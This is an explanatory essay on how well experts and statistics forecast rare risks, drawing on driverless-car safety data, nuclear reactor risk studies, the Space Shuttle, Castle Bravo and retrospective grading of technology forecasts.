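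Drivers tend to rate their own driving highly. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with the rest of their group's, and 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves in the more skilful half. A crash doesn't necessarily correct this. Preston and Harris (1965), in *Psychology of Drivers in Traffic Accidents*, compared 50 drivers whose crashes had put them in hospital with 50 similar drivers who had no crashes on record. The two groups rated their own driving about equally highly, although the police held most of the drivers in hospital responsible for their crashes.

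Car designers know far more than drivers do about how a car behaves, but that may not tell them how many people will die in it. Anti-lock brakes, for example, keep the wheels turning during an emergency stop so that the driver can still steer. Kahane and Dang (2009) studied their effect using American crash records in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*. Cars with the brakes had about 6% fewer crashes overall, but the net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. They hit fewer pedestrians but ran off the road more often. In the terms used for AI, the designers' capability forecast was correct, but predicting deaths required a separate impact forecast that also depended on drivers.

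Road safety professionals can make similar mistakes, such as assuming that painting a crosswalk always protects pedestrians. *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (Zegeer and colleagues, 2005) compared 1,000 painted crossings in American cities with 1,000 unpainted ones, all at sites without traffic lights or stop signs. On two-lane roads, the paint made no detectable difference. On busy roads with more lanes, the painted crossings had more pedestrian crashes, even after allowing for the number of people who used them.

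Researchers' assumptions also need checking. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of automatic emergency braking in which researchers made the seemingly reasonable assumption that a system that monitors the road ahead wouldn't affect how often other cars hit the vehicle from behind. But a larger analysis that used actual mileage suggests that cars with the system may be hit from behind slightly less often. If so, the study measured the system's benefit against the wrong baseline.

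The meta-analysis of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite in favour of formulas, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than professionals. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones, and professionals did relatively worse when they had interview information. The studies were about human health and behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about roads, but they suggest that a professional who overrides a good crash model because a junction "feels" dangerous will usually make the forecast worse.

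The authorities on crash rates are therefore the people who have the records and know how to analyse them. Engineers still contribute a great deal to the formula. Somebody had to suspect that lane width mattered before anyone could measure its effect, and a regression on data from old roads can't predict that a new kind of barrier will fail. But once a question has enough past cases, an engineer's suspicion is a hypothesis to test against them.

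### How far a car must drive to prove itself

When a new kind of driver appears, there are no past cases to consult. Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to travel before their driving record alone could show that they were as safe as people. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is a chance of F = 0.0000000109 per mile. A car with the same chance of causing a death in every mile would get through n miles without one with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that a car is no worse than this, the testers need a record so long that a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of producing it:

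(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 2.996/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. The blog Driverless Future objects that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. It gives figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, so counting crashes would lower the human rate and raise the required mileage by about 9%. The calculation makes a bigger simplification by treating every mile as equally dangerous and assuming that the car stays the same, although companies keep changing the software.

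The 275 million miles also have to be free of deaths, and even a car with half the human death rate would have about a 78% chance of at least one death over that distance. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles.

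*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such estimates for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. It has little effect on the 5 billion figure, since a car 20% safer than a human driver would cause about 43 deaths over that distance, and Kalra and Paddock consider the approximation adequate above 30. But the criticism holds for very safe cars. For a car 80% safer than human drivers, the formula behind the 5 billion figure gives only 78 million miles, which can't be enough because even a car that never killed anyone would need 275 million.

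Less serious harms are much easier to study because they are more common. A self-driving car would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that its injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Self-driving taxis came later than many people in the industry had predicted, but they now have a substantial record. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of people driving in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

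| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The result for injuries has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found an 80% reduction. As Kalra and Paddock's figures suggested, a few million miles were enough to learn something about injuries.

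The size of the reduction depends on the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison. Drivers don't report all injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Location matters more, since Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, but here using the wrong city could change the estimate more than threefold. Scanlon and colleagues report that even within San Francisco, the areas of early testing were safer than the county average, while the later taxi service covered areas where the expected crash rate was over 30% above it. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks for where its cars drive, but not for some other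 factors, such as the time of day.

Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, also point out that the federal government requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. By December 2025 only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis, so the statisticians with the data work for the company that designs the cars. It helps that Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets outsiders download the figures, but its publicity still calls for some care. In September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. It calculated that number by subtracting the injury crashes its cars had from the number it estimates human drivers would have had, so the result depends on that estimate.

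None of this shows how often the cars kill people, because Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. In the March 2026 edition of its data, which covered 220.6 million miles, Waymo said it didn't list fatal crashes separately because it hadn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The total is now close to 275 million, but the data don't show that the cars drove 271 million miles without a death. At the national human rate, about 3 deaths would be expected over that distance, so one or two more or fewer would greatly change the death rate. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

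A large percentage reduction can rest on very few crashes. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have averaged about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

A car with 95% fewer serious crashes probably also kills fewer people. This assumes that deaths fall roughly in line with serious injuries, which would be wrong if automated cars rarely crashed but had unusually deadly crashes when they did. Waymo has some evidence from simulations, in which it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all of these crashes, and automation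 could add new dangers. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks, and an attack or a faulty update might affect thousands of cars on the same day. We can learn little about that risk from a long safe record if nothing like it happened during those miles.

### How insurers price a loss that nobody has had

Insurers have to set prices long before anyone has driven billions of miles. If a new customer resembles existing ones, insurers can use credibility weighting, which is essentially the road engineer's method. They start from the rate for the most similar customers and move towards the new customer's own record as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to automated cars that move into new driving conditions.

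Waymo's early insurance record shows why the weighting is useful. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re found no bodily injury claims over Waymo's first 3.8 million miles, a 100% reduction compared with human drivers. A sensible insurer would still have charged for that cover. Suppose human drivers would have had 4 claims over the same distance, and the insurer used k = 0.5. Then w would be 1/3, and the insurer would allow for about 1.3 claims, a reduction of 67%. After 25.3 million miles the measured reduction was 92%, so the insurer's estimate would have been too low and the early figure of 100% was too high. Insurers may face a similar problem in London and Munich, where Waymo plans to operate and is working with the insurer Allianz Partners. American claims are a useful starting point, but nobody yet knows how much weight they deserve on European streets.

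For some risks, insurers have no similar customers to start from. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes how American insurers deal with kinds of terrorism that have never happened. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, they must estimate their losses from invented attacks. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at eleven in the morning, with a light wind from the southwest. Each insurer had to work out what it would pay for damaged buildings, closed businesses and injured workers in the area.

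An insurer can estimate fairly well how much it would lose if a bomb went off, because it knows which buildings it covers and what they are worth. But it can't work out from this how likely a bomb is. Insurers can sell the cover without a good estimate of that likelihood, because they can limit what they pay and because the Act has the government share the largest losses. The premium they charge is therefore weak evidence of how likely they think an attack is.

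Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI and include the probabilities. One group would write detailed stories of possible disasters, and underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. In the simplest version of their model, the expected yearly loss is the expected number of events per year times the average cost of an event. They recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. They show mathematically that, under some assumptions, this process gives better estimates than relying only on past disasters.

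This would probably help people think of dangers they had overlooked and consider how much damage each could do. The frequencies would be harder to estimate, because the underwriters would have no claims to learn from.

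## Expert estimates of accidents that had not yet happened

The officials who promoted nuclear power wanted to know the probability of a severe accident. In 1957, before the United States had a commercial reactor in operation, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. The Commission also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

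### How engineers calculated the chance of a meltdown

In 1972 the Commission replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people, who spent three years and $4 million on the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took it over in 1975 and published it that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400. The study covered the two types of water-cooled reactor then in commercial use in America. These reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts.

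The team drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and works forwards, branching on whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the building holds the radioactivity in. A fault tree starts with a failure further along, such as emergency cooling that doesn't start, and works backwards to the smaller failures that could cause it. Nobody had good records of whole emergency systems failing, but the team could find data on pumps, pipes, valves and human mistakes.

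Suppose emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if their shared valve sticks. If each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the valve 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing cooling is about 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011. If a large pipe bursts once in 10,000 reactor-years, a burst followed by loss of cooling melts the core about once in 9 million reactor-years. The team examined thousands of such sequences and added up the probabilities of those that ended in a core melt. The total was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the hundred reactors that America expected to have by 1980.

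The Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated that most core melts would kill nobody. It put the chance of an accident with 3,300 deaths at about one in a billion per reactor per year, a thousand times lower than the 1957 estimate for an accident of about the same size. No reactor accident has quickly killed thousands of people, so we still cannot tell which estimate was closer.

### What the reviewers found

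Critics attacked the study so strongly that the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method and couldn't say whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The study had allowed for an error of about a factor of 5 in either direction, which put the probability of a core melt between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000.

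One of their reasons was that a single cause can disable several parts at once. In the example above, both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from floods that stop both pumps, they fail together about 1 time in 1,000. Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can prove a set of trees includes every route to an accident. The trees also overstated some risks because they left out operators' ability to improvise, as operators did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

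Operating experience provided very little evidence about a rate this low. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars, 300 reactor-years without a core melt show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100 per year. Adding the US Navy's 2,000 reactor-years, if they were also free of core melts, would lower the limit to about 1 in 770, but Lewis and colleagues doubted that naval reactors were similar enough to count.

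An interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, whether the findings might be right even though nobody could measure whether they were. "That's exactly right," he said. The NRC disavowed the study's executive summary, and the campaign group WISE International quotes the NRC as saying it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

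In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with a routine fault that shut the reactor down. A valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified faults that require a shutdown, small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to these findings in its research and regulation. According to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the accident rescued WASH-1400 from irrelevance. Fault trees and event trees now play a major role in NRC regulation.

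The engineers' ranking of dangers turned out to be more useful than their estimate of the total risk. A ranking requires less accuracy, because an error that affects every route to an accident equally doesn't change the order. It can also be useful even if no one ever tests it. For example, the study found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one reactor type, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it.

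### Which meltdowns belong in the count

Since 1975, reactor cores have melted at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Whether these accidents discredit the figure of 1 in 20,000 depends on which reactors one counts. The reactor-years below are rough estimates that assume about 100 reactors in America and 400 worldwide for most of the period. The last column gives the chance of at least as many accidents as actually happened if that figure were correct.

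| Reactors counted | Reactor-years since 1975 | Accidents | Cores melted | Chance of this many accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 4,500 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| The two types in the study, worldwide | 15,000 | 2 | 4 | 17% |
| All power reactors | 18,000 | 3 | 5 | 6% |

The study's defenders can reasonably leave out Chernobyl, because the study never considered its Soviet design. They could also leave out Fukushima, because the study covered only American plants. The one remaining accident is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 180,000. A critic would add smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, such as the one at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980, and including them would lower the 6% to about 1%.

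Counting cores instead of accidents makes the estimate look much worse. Four cores in 15,000 reactor-years is 1 in 3,750, just outside the study's range, and at the study's estimated rate the chance of four unrelated core melts would be under 1%. But the three at Fukushima were related, because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Lewis and colleagues had warned about shared causes, and were not convinced that earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

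The estimate of 1 in 20,000 was probably too low for the world's reactors, but perhaps by a factor of only 3 to 5, which is quite good for a forecast of an accident that had never happened. Some defenders of the study thought the estimate was too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, although it agreed that the error ranges were much too narrow. Science Applications had helped calculate the study's fault trees and event trees, so it was partly defending its own work. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper that compared the predictions with operating experience, cites a milder defence by the electricity industry's research institute. The institute accepted that the study had perhaps understated its uncertainty, but not necessarily "greatly".

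### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, on the programme's twenty-fifth flight, and all seven people on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and wrote in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

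NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of at least two losses would be about 39% if the risk per flight were 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000. This comparison is a little unfair to the managers, because Feynman interviewed the engineers after the first loss. But *Columbia* was lost in the 110 flights that followed, and the chance of at least one loss in those flights would be 67% at 1 in 100 and only about 0.1% at 1 in 100,000.

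Some of the difference came from the choice of reference class. The launch range's safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000, and each Shuttle had two such rockets. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no people. They wrote that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

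*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the engineers who warned about *Challenger* with people who warn about AI, and argues that both had to rely on expert judgement because there were no large statistical trials. This is true of the specific danger that Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers warned about. But for the overall risk, the engineers had a record of thousands of rocket flights, and AI has no similar record.

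A base rate also includes failures that nobody has thought of. *Columbia* was lost because foam from the external fuel tank damaged its wing. Feynman had studied the solid-fuel rockets, the main engines and the computers, but not the tank or the wing. A fault tree for the parts he studied would not have included this accident, while a rough failure rate of 1 in 100 for rockets in general allowed for accidents like it.

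### Why the estimates differed a thousandfold

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source | Estimate per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, for undiscovered faults alone | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
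| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman based his own figure on the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise in 500 engine flights. Having three engines on each Shuttle raised the risk, but a failure might do no wider harm, so he left the figure at 1 in 500.

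The engineers in the table disagreed with each other as well as with the managers. The manufacturer's engineers gave a figure about 30 times lower than the engineers at Marshall, who reported to the managers who said 1 in 100,000. The two lowest estimates came from the company that made the engines and the managers responsible for the programme. This suggests that having a stake in the answer mattered as well as technical knowledge, though the evidence is weak because there were so few groups.

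Feynman put more emphasis on how NASA interpreted its successes. Hot gas had partly eroded the rubber seals in the solid-fuel rockets on earlier flights. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers hadn't meant the seals to erode at all. Feynman wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor.

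NASA had also relaxed its rules for the main engines. Inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, which counted as failures under the aviation authority's rules. NASA then counted a blade as a failure only if it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Each safe flight seemed to confirm that the looser rule was good enough. Feedback misled the typhoid doctor in much the same way, but NASA's feedback made people less worried, and it continued until the seals failed.

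### Two calculations about nuclear bombs

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world. They calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. The atmosphere did not ignite when they tested the bomb in July 1945.

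Nine years later, physicists from the same laboratory, Los Alamos, got a different calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT, with a possible range of 4 to 8 million. The actual explosion was equal to 15 million tons. The designers had left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that lithium-7 supplied most of the bomb's energy.

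In *Castle Bravo*, an official history of the test, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. The bomb's designers were specialists in a hard science who knew that a mistake could be dangerous. Ord and colleagues point out that the designers understood the relevant theory but applied it wrongly.

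Ruling out a fire in the atmosphere was easier than predicting Bravo's yield. The physicists only had to show that energy losses would exceed gains, so they could be wrong about both amounts and still be right about which was larger. The Bravo team needed an accurate estimate of the yield. Still, omitting an important reaction could have made the physicists' answer wrong too. The bomb test showed that their conclusion was correct, but not how likely they had been to make a mistake.

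### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turn this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the experts' argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is all that the experts have calculated. P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. Then

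P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The chance that an expert's argument contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Long arguments are also more likely to contain an error than short ones. One safety analysis for a particle accelerator took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

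*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The physics may imply a probability that low, but nobody can be that sure the physics is right.

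The hardest number to justify is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is very difficult to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would be two in a billion. If it were 1 in 10, the total would be 1 in 10,000. The formula therefore still requires a guess. Its main use is to show that a tiny calculated risk can't be trusted unless someone also explains why the risk would be small if the calculation were wrong.

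Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in an argument can also mean that the true risk is lower in general, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The correction hardly changes a moderate estimate. Suppose that an argument about AI extinction has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The 3% estimate of the XPT's median AI expert would stay at about 3%, while an estimate of 0.005%, the lowest of Freitas-Groff's averages, would rise to about 0.015%. The formula is mainly a warning against extreme confidence, including near-certainty that a catastrophe will happen.

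Independent arguments for the same conclusion make it much more reliable. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The collider's safety analysis used two such arguments. The first was that any black holes it produced would evaporate at once. The second was that if they didn't, similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

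### Famous failures are a selected sample

In these cases the specialists knew the machines well, but they left something out of their calculations or explained away evidence. Their stated ranges were too narrow even when the central estimate was reasonable. The Shuttle managers had the worst estimate, although NASA's engineers could have given them a much better one. Anyone who asks an organization for a risk estimate would do well to ask the people closest to the work separately.

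None of this shows how often experts underestimate risks. Castle Bravo is famous because it went wrong, and few people could name another of the 67 nuclear tests the United States carried out in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. Flawed safety arguments are also easy to miss when no accident follows. The safety case for the RHIC, an American particle accelerator, relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had never destroyed the Earth. But nobody would be here to notice if they had, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers published this objection. When they corrected for it, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

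A fair test would need a list of risk estimates compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, because people will remember the estimates for the disasters that happened. If specialists correctly estimate a thousand unrelated risks at 1 in 1,000 each, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of the disasters will happen.

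## How past forecasts of new technology turned out

Old technology forecasts are a fairer test than famous accidents, because several researchers have graded every prediction on whole lists, including the forgettable ones. In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future, and Anthony Wiener published one of the best-known lists in *The Year 2000*. The list named a hundred innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century.

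### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) recruited eight people with experience in a range of scientific fields to grade the list. They worked independently and used a five-point scale, where 1 meant "Bingo", 3 meant "Not Yet" and 5 meant that they wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% were. The judges gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communications, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation (listed twice, for short and long periods), mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

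About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because its capabilities were already rising and its costs falling steadily in 1967. But other fields had been moving quickly too. Kay (1998) points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who projected the past pace of progress forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics. Kay also mentions automated grocery stores, which engineers could have built but shoppers didn't want.

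Kahn and Wiener seem to have been very confident about their main list of 100 innovations. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. They called a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers that they gave each innovation on the main list a probability above 83%.

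If Kahn and Wiener had said 90% for every item and 45 came true, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser also considers a more generous reading in which "very likely" could mean as little as 65%, which would still have scored about 0.29. Kahn and Wiener could have replied that they never stated these probabilities, and that they had said in their book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

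### Military technology for 2020

A more recent study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), had a much more encouraging result. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, nearly all made in the 1990s. The forecasts came from a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army planning project, a magazine article and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields, and at least four graded each one.

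A forecast got full marks if someone, anywhere in the world, had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or used one, if only experimentally, even if no army had widely adopted it. The judges could also give partial credit, for example if a machine existed but did only half of what the forecaster expected. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, paying extra attention to whoever knew the field best.

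The average mark was 0.76. As with the 1967 list, forecasts about information did better. The 38 on sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles. Forecasts about weapons aimed at targets in plain view averaged 0.50.

Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to grade, which probably raised the 0.76 score. Two of their other choices didn't favour the forecasters. They removed caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", and they graded the forecasts two years before the deadline. The list also contains contradictory forecasts. One source expected no laser weapons on vehicles or aircraft by 2020, while others expected an aircraft that could shoot down another with a laser. Some forecasts on such a list will probably be right whatever happens, which is little evidence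 of any one forecaster's skill.

### Getting the year right

Predicting when a technology will arrive is harder than predicting that it will exist by some distant date. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 300 forecasts. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For instance, a 1990 forecast of an invention in 2000 succeeded if the invention appeared between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones.

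Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate. But experts' forecasts included the most events that eventually happened, so they concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

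One of the team later repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents on technology, population, energy and other subjects. The researchers could establish what had happened for 435 of them, and used 423 in the analysis. The table gives the results for the methods with a reasonable number of forecasts:

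| Method | Forecasts | Happened close to the predicted year | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Extending a trend by judgement | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Experts came last in both columns, which contradicts the earlier finding that they were best at predicting whether something would happen. Forecast length also made no clear difference this time, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 37% beyond that.

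But of the 61 expert forecasts in the bottom row that the researchers could check, 60 came from a single report that the RAND Corporation published in 1964. The table therefore mostly compares one group of experts in the early 1960s with documents from later decades that used other methods. The RAND experts' predictions that came true did so about six years earlier than expected, on average.

Mullins also compared each method with a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. For this, the researchers assumed that a guesser picks any length from 1 to 36 years and that the event is equally likely in any year of a 59-year period. Experts did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Mullins concludes that all the methods beat an uninformed guess. The statistical test doesn't support that conclusion, because it checked only whether methods did worse than guessing,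 not whether they did better.

### Why the percentages don't compare

Put side by side, the studies seem to disagree wildly about whether anyone can forecast technology:

| Study | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Average grade of "good" or better from eight judges | 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | A working system exists by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues, over ten years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
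| Mullins | Same 30% rule | 36% |

Kott and Perconti describe their 0.76 as far higher than the 14%, but the two figures come from different scoring rules, so they don't show that Army forecasters were five times as good. If a drone had worked ten years earlier than forecast, the Army's judges would have given the forecast full marks, but it could have counted as a failure under the 30% rule.

The 30% rule also treats similar errors differently, as it does with two forecasts that most people would probably call nearly right. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level around 2005, which the rule counts as a success because a 28-year forecast may be off by 8.4 years. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%. Mullins recorded a failure because the figure had already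 reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and a 12-year forecast may be off by only 3.6 years.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, came away thinking that nobody should draw major conclusions from it. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he lists the obstacles that he met whenever he tried to learn from old long-range forecasts. Vague wording comes first. In 1964, for example, the RAND experts predicted that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use for finding information some time between 1971 and 1991. The internet is the obvious candidate, but when it arrived depends on how many people "wide access" requires:

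| Meaning of "wide access" | Roughly when the internet reached it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of people | 1970s | Correct |
| Millions of people | About 1990 | Just in time |
| Billions of people | After 2005 | At least 14 years late |

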